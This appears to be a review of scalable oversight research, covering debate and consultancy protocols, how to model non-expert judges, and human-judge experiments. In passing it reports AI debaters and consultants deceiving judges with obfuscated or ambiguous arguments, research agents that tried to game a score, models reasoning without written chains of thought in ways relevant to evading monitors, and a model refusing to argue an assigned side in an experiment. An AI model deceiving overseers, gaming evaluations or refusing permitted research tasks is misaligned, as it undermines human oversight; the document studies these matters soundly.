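# Substitutes for non-expert human judges in debate and oversight experiments

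## Why do oversight experiments need a judge who does not know the answer?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that seeks ways to supervise AI systems on tasks the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided. Researchers test these methods in experiments where a judge who lacks some of the knowledge or skill needed to answer a question must reach a verdict with help from a more capable AI system. The methods are ultimately meant for human judges, but in many of the experiments a language model acts as the judge.

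Developers train language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and those judgements become the signal that shapes its later behaviour. This works while people can tell a good output from a bad one. When they cannot, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful without necessarily being so, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls for supervision, such as labels, reward signals or critiques, that remains effective after models have reached broadly human-level performance. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the common strategy of reducing a hard problem to easier ones that humans can judge reliably.

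### Debate and consultancy on a single question

Debate applies that strategy through competition. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a game between two AI systems before a human judge. Later experimenters have usually run it much like this invented example. The question is why the pilot in a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words turned the ship around. Answer A is that the fuel was running low. Answer B, which is correct, is that she recognised a voice on the radio. Only the debaters can read the story. Debater A must defend answer A, and debater B must defend answer B. They write their opening arguments at the same time and may quote from the story, and a software tool marks every quotation that matches the text. Debater A quotes a line in which the pilot frowns at the fuel gauge. In the second round, debater B quotes the engineer's report,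 two pages later, that the tanks are full, and debater A has to explain it away. After a set number of rounds, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used three rounds and capped the whole transcript at 900 words.

Debate is a zero-sum game, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and neither is rewarded for honesty itself. Irving and colleagues based their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a lying debater loses to an opponent who exposes the lie, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The judge also does not have to hear every argument. The full case for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies. A debate follows only one path through it, but strong opponents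 each steer towards the path that serves them best, so the result is evidence about the rest of the tree.

A formal analogue of debate replaces the human judge with an algorithm H, whose running time must grow only polynomially with the size of the question q. Alone, H can settle only the questions it can compute directly as H(q). If one system supplies a supporting argument x, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". An opponent who replies with y extends this to "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", and further exchanges add more "there is" and "for every" clauses. Irving and colleagues proved that with polynomially many exchanges and perfect play, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. However, the proof lets the theorist pick a suitable H for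 each problem, and nobody can choose human judges that freely.

Consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a comparison for debate, has no opponent. A single AI system, the consultant, is randomly assigned to argue for A or for B. The judge, who does not know whether the assigned answer is correct, asks questions and decides whether to believe the consultant. A consultant assigned A would quote the frown at the fuel gauge and leave out the full tanks, so the judge would have to draw them out through questions. Michael and colleagues meant this to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a single adviser is as likely to mislead as to inform. In open consultancy, the system argues for the answer it prefers. This is closer to ordinary use, since *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.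 A gullible judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time in consultancy, but as often as the consultant is in open consultancy.

### What judge accuracy measures

The experimenter has an answer key that the judge never sees. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the key. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues ran every question twice, once with a consultant arguing for each answer, and averaged the two results.

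A judge's accuracy under a protocol does not show how much the protocol helped, because the judge might have done as well without it. Experimenters therefore also measure an unaided baseline, the accuracy of the same judge given only the question and answer options. The difference between the two is the protocol's contribution. The ceiling is the accuracy of an expert judge, who has the whole source text. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, model judges scored 48% unaided (about the same as guessing), 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate, while an expert model judge scored 92.5%. Debate thus closed about 62% of the gap between the unaided baseline and the ceiling, and consultancy about 13%.

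This calculation doesn't work if the judge already knows the answer. A judge who remembers the story of the pilot picks B whether the debate was good or bad. Accuracy is then high under every protocol, and comparing protocols measures the judge's memory.

Experimenters try to exclude judges who already know the answer. Michael and colleagues used only questions about fictional stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, so that general knowledge would not help. They also asked each judge for a probability before the first argument, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. Bowman and colleagues recruited five people for each of two tasks and left one person per task out of the results because that person knew too much to serve as a non-expert. The excluded person scored 84% unaided on specialised exam questions, against 57% for the others, and 89% against 49% on stories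 under a time limit. Language models are harder to screen. Michael and colleagues warned that a model judge might draw on prior knowledge of a story instead of the debate, since the QuALITY stories they used are in the public domain and probably appear in the training data of OpenAI's model GPT-4.

Bowman and colleagues based their experiment on sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, in which the model's ability on a task is sandwiched between that of non-experts and that of experts. In medicine, for example, a large language model has memorised more research than any one clinician, but also much that is outdated or false. Non-clinicians try to get only appropriate advice out of it, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature, and stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded. Experts then check whether they have. The non-experts are in the position everyone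 would be in with a system more capable than any expert, except that here experts can catch their mistakes. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) expresses the result as the gap between the alignment achieved with non-expert supervision and that achieved with expert supervision.

Bowman and colleagues also allowed a cheaper version, in which an existing answer key replaces the experts. Researchers can use the key to check whether a verdict is right, but not to measure how much an expert could have got out of the same model.

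### Why the judge's reasoning matters

An answer key can do much of the experts' job, which is to say what is correct. The non-expert's job is to be persuaded or not, and Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that only experiments on people can show how people do this. Debaters learn to say whatever wins, which depends on how the judge reasons. Some judges give up their biases once someone points them out, so honesty is a good strategy with them because an honest debater can point out the bias. Others welcome any statement that fits what they already believe, and the best strategy with them is to feed the bias. On this view, debate is an amplifier that would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition and said it might vary widely between questions. They did not know which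 side of it people fall on and could not work it out from theory.

They also say that in a useful test, the experimenter must know the true answer, the false answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The judge must still be able to check something, so a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw is useless.

In one informal trial, two debaters who knew theoretical computer science argued before a layperson about whether two classes of problems are probably equal. The layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater. The honest debater could not see what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. A language model trained on computer science textbooks would probably not have misread the question, so an experiment with that model as judge could easily have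 missed the flaw in the format.

Language models in 2019 could not debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. Models now play the debaters in much of this research, and researchers would like to replace the human judge too. AISI still calls for trials of new oversight protocols with human participants.

### Why researchers look for substitutes

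Researchers replace human judges mainly to save time and money. Irving and Askell thought that training a very capable system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions. Irving and colleagues expected in 2018 that there might not be enough human time to judge every debate, so they suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and comparing its verdicts with human ones on the same debates. Their only experiment already used a machine judge. Two agents competed to influence the classification of a handwritten digit by an image classifier that received only a few of the digit's pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

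Experiments with human judges are slow. Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies between February and August 2023, and the human study by Khan and colleagues took more than a thousand hours of annotators' time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues replaced the non-experts with models "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed", and covered nine tasks with about five million calls to language models. They also used an answer key in place of experts, so people filled neither role.

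The difference in pace has grown now that AI agents run experiments themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as teacher. Methods were scored by the share of the performance gap between teacher and strong model that they recovered. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, although their best method brought no significant improvement on a production model and some agents tried to game the score. Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single objective measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner likewise gave their agents tasks on which "an objective benchmark, not a fallible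 human" decides, and named scalable oversight as a contrasting case. When people judge the debates in an experiment, agents that can set up a new variant within hours have to wait for them to read the transcripts, a delay that a model judge removes.

It also raises the question of how closely the model's verdicts resemble a person's, which can't be answered with an automatic score. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in alignment research that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. These include judgements of this sort, about how much can be learned from a proxy about the thing it represents.

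A substitute has to reproduce the non-expert's weakness, which may be a lack of facts, reasoning skill or time. The simplest choice is a weaker model, on the assumption that the gap between it and a stronger model is roughly like the gap between a person and a more capable AI system. Some researchers instead tell a strong model to act as if it lacked knowledge that it has, an approach called feigned ignorance. Researchers can also build a judge that lacks the knowledge, either by keeping the relevant material out of its training data or by using further training to remove what it has learned.

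## In what ways can a judge be weaker than the system it oversees?

Suppose two AI systems debate whether an online shop's program has a bug. Debater A argues that the program can put one customer's goods into another customer's basket, and debater B disagrees. The judge is allowed to read the whole program, which is 400 lines of Python. Debater A is right. One function adds an item to a basket, and starts from an empty list if it isn't given a basket. Python creates that list only once and reuses it, so goods from earlier customers stay in it. Debater B points out that the program almost always supplies a basket. The exception is when a customer logs out during payment and comes back, and to see this the judge has to follow the basket through four functions in different parts of the file.

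A Java programmer might follow the basket through all four functions but assume that Python makes a fresh list each time. This judge has a knowledge gap, a missing fact. A student who has memorized the rule about lists might lose track of the basket by the third function. The student has a reasoning gap, a lack of the skill needed to put the facts together. An experienced Python programmer with two minutes to decide might never reach the fourth function. This judge has a time gap, with the facts and the skill but too little time to use them. UK AISI's research agenda *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes human evaluation as limited by "expertise, cost, or time", where expertise covers both knowledge and reasoning.

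All three judges may side with debater B and may have the same unaided baseline. Some theoretical work treats such judges as the same. For example, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives each judge a single capability number that rises with the judge's unaided accuracy. This is convenient in a mathematical model, but an honest debater would have to help each judge differently, by quoting the rule to the Java programmer, taking the student through one function at a time, and sending the hurried expert straight to the fourth function.

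### A test for telling the gaps apart

An experimenter can find out what a judge lacks by supplying it. Supplying the facts closes a knowledge gap, supplying time closes a time gap, and a reasoning gap survives both. The test needs four measurements on a set of similar questions: the judge's accuracy alone (A₀), with the relevant facts (A_F), with more time (A_T) and with both (A_FT). If E is an expert's accuracy, the judge's whole shortfall splits into four parts:

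E − A₀ = (A_F − A₀) + (A_T − A₀) + (A_FT − A_F − A_T + A₀) + (E − A_FT)

These are the gain from facts alone, the gain from time alone, the extra gain that appears only when the judge has both, and the remainder, which measures the reasoning gap. The table gives invented figures for judges of programs like the shop's, on which an expert scores 95%.

| Judge | Alone | With facts | With time | With both |
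|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java programmer | 52% | 91% | 53% | 93% |
| Student | 52% | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Python programmer with two minutes | 52% | 53% | 92% | 93% |
| Java programmer with two minutes | 52% | 55% | 54% | 92% |

The Java programmer with two minutes needs both the rule about lists and enough time to apply it. An experimenter who tried providing facts and time separately but never together would see almost no improvement and wrongly conclude that the judge's weakness was in reasoning.

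Some facts are useless without training. A person who has never programmed gains nothing from the rule about lists, even with an afternoon to think about it, so the test counts this as a reasoning gap. A year's course in programming might close it. Whether a judge has a reasoning gap therefore depends on how much time an overseer could realistically have. The judge also must not use the extra time to gather facts, so the Java programmer in the "with time" column may not consult a Python manual.

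Another difficulty is that a text that gives a judge facts can also give it reasoning. Kenton and colleagues used two versions of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, one of which comes with an article that explains the answer. Comparing a judge's accuracy with and without the article doesn't isolate a knowledge gap, because the explanation also supplies reasoning. A large improvement could mean that the judge lacked either knowledge or reasoning. A textbook chapter that states the relevant laws and leaves the judge to apply them would separate the two better.

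### Producing each gap in a model

Hiding a text from the judge creates the cleanest knowledge gap, because the experimenter knows exactly what is missing and can restore it. Khan and colleagues' model judges could only guess without the story but were nearly always right with it, so almost all of their weakness was a lack of knowledge. UK AISI proposes a similar gap for AI agents, where the judge does not see every action the agent took. Leaving material out of a model's training data also creates a knowledge gap, but it is harder to be sure what the model has learned from other sources.

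Researchers usually produce a reasoning gap by choosing a smaller or older model as judge and letting it see everything the debaters see. Such a model generally also knows less, so the gap is partly one of knowledge. It is closer to a pure reasoning gap on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles that require little factual knowledge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5% of these puzzles alone, judge the answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5%. Compared with open consultancy, a form of debate in which a critic agrees or disagrees with the proposed answer raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 14 percentage points.

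On programming problems, however, a critic did not help the small model Qwen3-4B judge the larger Qwen3.5-35B, even though Qwen3-4B solved only 52% of the problems alone and the larger model solved 65%. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to the critic being hardly better than the judge at recognising a correct solution. A judge has to check answers, and a model can be clearly worse at solving problems without being much worse at checking them. Experimenters who want a reasoning gap should therefore measure how well the models check answers. Elasky and colleagues caution that the pattern rests on only five pairs of models.

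A model that ranks lower on general benchmarks may still have the relevant knowledge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used model judges that ranked below the debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life made of mirror images of natural molecules. Before any debate, the models chose the correct statement 79.6% of the time and people 48.5%. On these questions, the models therefore had much less to learn from the debater than people did.

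### Why a token limit is not a deadline

To create a time gap, the experimenter can limit how much a model judge reads or how much it writes before it answers. A reading limit, however, tends to create a knowledge gap instead. A programmer in a hurry chooses which functions to skip, perhaps badly, but a judge given only the first 100 lines of the shop's program cannot know what the rest contains, however long it thinks. Some researchers limit a simulated reader's memory, which is closer to forgetting than to haste.

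Researchers can weaken a judge that is a reasoning model by limiting how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it can write before answering. Reasoning models use these tokens to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. If tokens limit a model's reasoning as time limits a person's, a judge with fewer tokens should resemble a person judging in a hurry.

There is some evidence that reasoning models and people put more effort into the same problems. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report an earlier study in which the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning predicted how long people took on the same problems. The correlation was 0.57 on average within task types and 0.97 between them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a similar link on problems that involve finding the most likely explanation of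 some facts. However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general correspondence on tasks with invented words.

Even when human time and model token use both rise with difficulty, they rise at different rates. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that people took 31% longer on harder content moderation decisions than on easier ones, while six models wrote between 51% and 306% more. So no fixed number of tokens is equivalent to two minutes of a person's time. The correlations also show only which problems take longer, not whether a model that runs out of tokens makes the same mistakes as a person who runs out of time.

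In practice, the effect of a limit depends heavily on how the experimenter imposes it:

- **Asking the model to hurry.** Models then write less, but *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that their accuracy on two easier sets of questions stayed almost the same.
- **Lowering the effort setting.** Some models have a setting for how much they reason. When Hu and Wang varied it in two open models, the number of tokens spent on arithmetic barely changed. They concluded that the setting works as an upper limit, which easy problems never reach.
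- **Imposing a hard cap.** In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a cap of 1,024 tokens cut the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning from 72% to 53%. Yet Phi-4, which does not reason at length, scored 79% with about 380 tokens per answer. The problems did not need more than 1,024 tokens, so the cap seems mainly to have interrupted a model that normally writes about 6,000.
- **Switching written reasoning off.** Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, tested models on decisions in changing situations, such as whether a developer should rerun a test. Without written reasoning, the accuracy of one model, Luna, fell from 89.9% to 43.5%, while that of another, Terra, fell only from 95.8% to 81.9%. These figures ignore how long the answers took.

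Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing anything down, and a token limit does not restrict that ability. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked it and related properties for AISI. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI's tests showed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems earlier models had solved would take about six. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that this kind of reasoning improves as the underlying models get better at predicting text.

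An experimenter who forbids such a model to write any reasoning may therefore still have a judge that can solve some problems that would take a student 40 minutes. That judge is a poor substitute for a programmer who has two minutes, and the experimenter cannot tighten the limit further because the model is already writing no reasoning. The experimenter can check whether a limit has any effect by running the same questions with and without it. If accuracy is no lower with the limit, then the limit has not created a time gap.

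### What weakness alone does not supply

Even a model that had the same limits in knowledge, skill and time as a human judge would differ from that judge in other ways relevant to a debate.

A judge can be weaker because it lacks knowledge, like someone who has never thought about supersonic passenger aircraft, or because it holds a false belief that the debate must first dislodge, like someone who is sure they never existed. Removing knowledge from a model produces at most the first weakness. Carro and colleagues tried to produce the second by writing a true or false belief into the model's instructions. Among people, about half of whom began with a false general belief, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, with the same mix of beliefs, went from 52.3% to 50.8%. When its instructions contained the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, whereas Gemini 2.5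 Pro's rose from 4% to 20% in the same position. The instructions told the models to keep to the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Carro and colleagues suspect that some of the results show how models deal with conflicting instructions rather than how they change their minds.

A judge may also defer to the system too much or too little. A person may accept what a confident machine says because it is usually right, or may distrust it for being a machine. Model judges can defer too. Elasky and colleagues found that in the two pairs of models where debate did not help, judges checked far fewer claims once a critic had joined, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. In the other three pairs, the judges did check the critic's claims. Using a weaker model as the judge does not determine how much it defers, or make it defer where a person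 would.

Human judges can tire or lose motivation, and researchers plan around this. Carro and colleagues held each debater to 100 words a turn to keep participants' attention, and recruited only people with an approval rate of 95% on Prolific, a platform for online studies. An overseer at the end of a long shift may read less carefully than these participants, and a debater could take advantage of that by making the transcript long and dull. A model judge may also handle long texts badly, but not because it has tired over many debates.

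People also learn from one debate to the next. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence the verdict. A working overseer might judge hundreds and notice, for example, that a debater who stops quoting the program usually has nothing left to quote. They might also pick up bad habits, such as trusting whoever sounds more technical. A model judge starts each debate from the same state unless the experimenter trains it further or shows it the earlier debates.

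Not all of these traits make people worse judges. Learning should often help, and a correct prior belief may too. A protocol tested with a model judge that lacks these traits could therefore look either better or worse than it would with people.

### Which gap matters most for more capable systems?

There is a good case for studying the knowledge gap, in which the judge lacks information that the system has. A highly capable system may have been trained on far more text than any overseer has read, and it will have information about what it did during a long task that nobody else watched. Experiments that hide a text from the judge recreate this gap directly. But this gap also has the clearest remedy, because an honest debater can quote the missing fact and the judge can check the quotation. The remedy fails only when the judge cannot check.

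The time gap matters because AI systems can produce far more work than people can read, even if much of that work may be understandable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives the example of a 200-page opinion by a human judge, which a sufficiently diligent reader can follow in principle. Debate was originally meant for this problem, since the judge can skip most of the tree of arguments if it can check the remaining steps. If every difficult piece of reasoning broke down into steps that a person could check, a reasoning gap would be just a time gap.

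*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that some of a superintelligent system's reasoning may be beyond human minds even with full access to it. UK AISI raises the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest system makes an argument whose mistakes an honest system cannot efficiently point out. Giving the judge more time would not help much if even the opponent cannot find the faulty step. Kenton and colleagues expect that, in the long run, superhuman systems will surpass people in mathematical and logical reasoning and creativity as well as factual knowledge.

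The reasoning gap therefore probably matters most for systems well beyond human ability. An organisation can reduce the other two gaps by buying access to information or hiring more reviewers, but neither gives its reviewers an ability that no person has. The other gaps may matter more for present systems, since a competent reviewer with enough time can still follow much of what they produce. In experiments with model judges, hiding a text from the judge gives the best control over what the judge lacks, but debaters can close that gap by quoting the text. Using a smaller model as the judge comes closer to reproducing the reasoning gap, but the experimenter then has to work out how much of the judge's weakness is due to missing knowledge.

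## What have experiments with human non-experts found, and what do they cost?

Debate had mixed results with human judges in three experiments that used stories from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY. It clearly helped in the one where judges could not see the story, but made no significant difference in the two where they could skim it.

### Debates about stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) limited what judges could learn about a story by giving them only 90 seconds to search its roughly 5,000 words. The 194 judges came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks. In some tasks they had only the story. In others they also had excerpts chosen by hired writers, either with or without a short argument for each answer. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer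 had tempted both hurried readers and people who had read the whole story. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions, so the excerpts helped but adding the arguments did not.

Ten extra words in an argument also made the judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. This is a small example of a judge exploit, a feature of an argument that persuades a particular judge without making the answer more likely to be right.

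*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a counter-argument on each side, because a liar in a one-turn debate never has to face a reply. The 16 judges had up to five minutes per verdict and could abstain. They were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% with only the story and excerpts. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that answering paid off only for a judge who was at least 75% sure, these figures fell to 64.7% and 66.7%, mainly because judges abstained more. The arguments made no significant difference under either set of bonuses.

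Michael and colleagues instead created a knowledge gap by hiding the story from the judges, who could question the debaters and decide when to stop. With human debaters, judges were 84% accurate in debate and 74% accurate in consultancy. Judges started near 50%, and the researchers estimated the ceiling at 92.5%, so debate closed about 80% of the accuracy gap and consultancy about 56%. Debates were also shorter, at 68% of the length of consultancies.

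Michael and colleagues suspect that judges who can skim a story rely on what they find there and pay little attention to the arguments. But their experiment also differed from the earlier ones in other ways. A debate could always go on for another round, so debaters had to expect a reply to everything they wrote, and judges could ask them to clear up misunderstandings. We can't tell from the three experiments which of these differences mattered.

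Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 played the debaters and consultants. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges as a consultant. They chose the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. The advantage of debate over consultancy therefore depends on how well the consultant can deceive.

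Both judges and honest debaters contributed to wrong verdicts. In 38% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence.

### Debates about physics and code

Debaters can't settle most physics questions with a quotation, as they often can with questions about a story. At OpenAI in 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people, mainly on simple physics questions with counterintuitive answers. AISI reports that dishonest debaters could win these with ambiguous language. A debater might say that a ball "has more force", meaning momentum in one reply and energy in the next. Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy. The opponent questions a saved copy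 of the debater from an earlier point in the debate, which can't adjust its answer to suit what came later. Experimenters can't fully reproduce this with human debaters, who remember the whole debate.

Dishonest debaters could also win with obfuscated arguments. According to Michael and colleagues, these arguments had many steps, and neither debater could say with confidence where the mistake was. An honest debater who insists there is a mistake but cannot find it looks to the judge much like a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their own debates, where debaters could quote the story. The physics debates were a small-scale search for the method's limits, so they show that obfuscated arguments exist but not how often such arguments would win.

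*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a New York University team's attempt to test debate across a much wider gap. Five people who could not program saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce. They could question the AI debaters and search the web. The team ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo argued about fairly easy programs, and the judges were right in eight debates and all ten consultancies. In the second, Claude 3 Opus argued about harder programs, and the judges were right in eight debates and nine consultancies.

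Such small samples can't show that consultancy is better than debate. The team took the high scores in consultancy as a sign that the test was invalid, because it was supposed to represent AI systems that can exploit an ignorant judge, and these models could not. One consultant had to defend the claim that "Hello world" contains a sentence beginning with the word "I", and appealed to a "conceptual logic" within the program. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for a wrong answer if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and sometimes changed sides. It did so less often on the harder programs, but there the debaters defending the right answer also made more mistakes. The team gave up on this version of the project for these reasons.

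The judges also made little use of the search engine, averaging between one and two searches per session. They didn't know enough to choose useful search terms. Several searched for the name of a variable, which the programmer can choose freely and which therefore means nothing outside that program. The team considered using a model as the judge, but saw that a model better at judging would also be more likely to know the answers.

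### Conversations with a single model

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants chatted freely with an AI assistant, with no opposing debater, and then answered a multiple-choice question. The exam questions came from MMLU, a collection of practice questions on school, university and professional subjects, and the story questions came from QuALITY. For each task, the table gives the accuracy of the model and of the four people whose results counted.

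| | Exam questions | Stories, with a five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, which suggested that plain conversation could be a promising starting point for oversight. Participants attributed the improvement to cross-examining the model. For example, they asked about each answer option separately and reset the conversation in between to see whether its answers stayed consistent.

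Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, obtained the transcripts and found that participants had sent the model fewer messages on exam questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6). Accuracy was highest when they had sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

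A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole result. Each question had four options, so a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. Suppose this person accepts the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions. The expected score is then 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which is what the participants achieved with the model. The person can reach this score without detecting any of the model's mistakes. However, the strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

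The calculation assumes that the model does as well on questions people don't know as on the others, but it probably does worse. Long conversations may be linked to wrong answers only because people talk for longer about questions that are hard for everyone. Recchia and colleagues found no such link on the stories. Participants had no time to read the whole story, so they seldom had an answer of their own.

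To remove the advantage of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on subjects that few people know: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers. Participants could talk freely with GPT-3.5, which was right on three questions out of four. Half of them first read an argument by the model for each answer, as in a one-round debate. Participants who read the arguments were right 73% of the time. Those who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by always believing it.

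In the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add that the arguments did raise accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, although they had not planned this analysis in advance. They also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model had given the wrong one when asked directly before the experiment. In 20 of these, the model argued for the right answer this time. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Catching contradictions would not help much against a model that lies consistently.

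### How research can strengthen a wrong belief

The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and a way to check the model's claims. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on the same four subjects. For each question, participants first gave a probability for each possible answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasons and gave new probabilities. They gave their final probabilities after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its accuracy on these questions was 75%.

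Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one question, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about a person who could do nothing but cry at a funeral. The two options differed only in that one used the word for "cry" and the other the word for "scream", and the list gave high priority to looking up both words.

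The lists did not help. Participants who had them answered 73% of the questions correctly and those without them answered 74% correctly, a difference that was not significant. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 and did no research would have scored 75%.

On the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants were on average more confident in its answer after doing research than before. Their confidence rose less than on the questions it got right, so the research had some value. One participant explained that nothing had specifically disputed the AI's answer, so the only possible conclusion was that the AI was correct.

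Two known biases could lead people to reason in this way. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues think that confirmation bias affected participants, and that they became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements and one false step, so people who check it will find support for most of its claims.

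Weak research probably contributed as well. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the points on its lists were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues report that ten other people, who did the research without AI help, also averaged 73%. This suggests that seeing GPT-4's answer neither helped nor harmed accuracy overall, but the group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

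The same bias could affect a debate, because judges who know which answer the overseen system prefers, or think they can guess, may lean towards it before the first argument. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect and recommend testing protocols on judges who have already seen the system's answer. Michael and colleagues' judges were assessing answers about an unfamiliar story, so they had no reason to favour either one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy after debate about COVID-19, a subject on which people do have opinions.

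Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several rounds, so their result is not evidence against such debates. But it does show that open consultancy is a demanding baseline. When they wrote, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a frontier model in which any oversight protocol had done better than open consultancy.

### Keeping judges ignorant, attentive and honest

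Human judges can learn enough during an experiment to stop being non-experts. Every debate about a story reveals part of it, so Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story. They warn that in other subjects, judges will gradually learn the material. Recchia and colleagues rewrote exam questions so that participants could not find the answers by searching for the exact wording.

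Excluding people who know too much has a drawback. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out their two best participants made it harder to notice cases in which the model's help makes no difference. They could not completely rule out that the two had cheated, but thought it more likely that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

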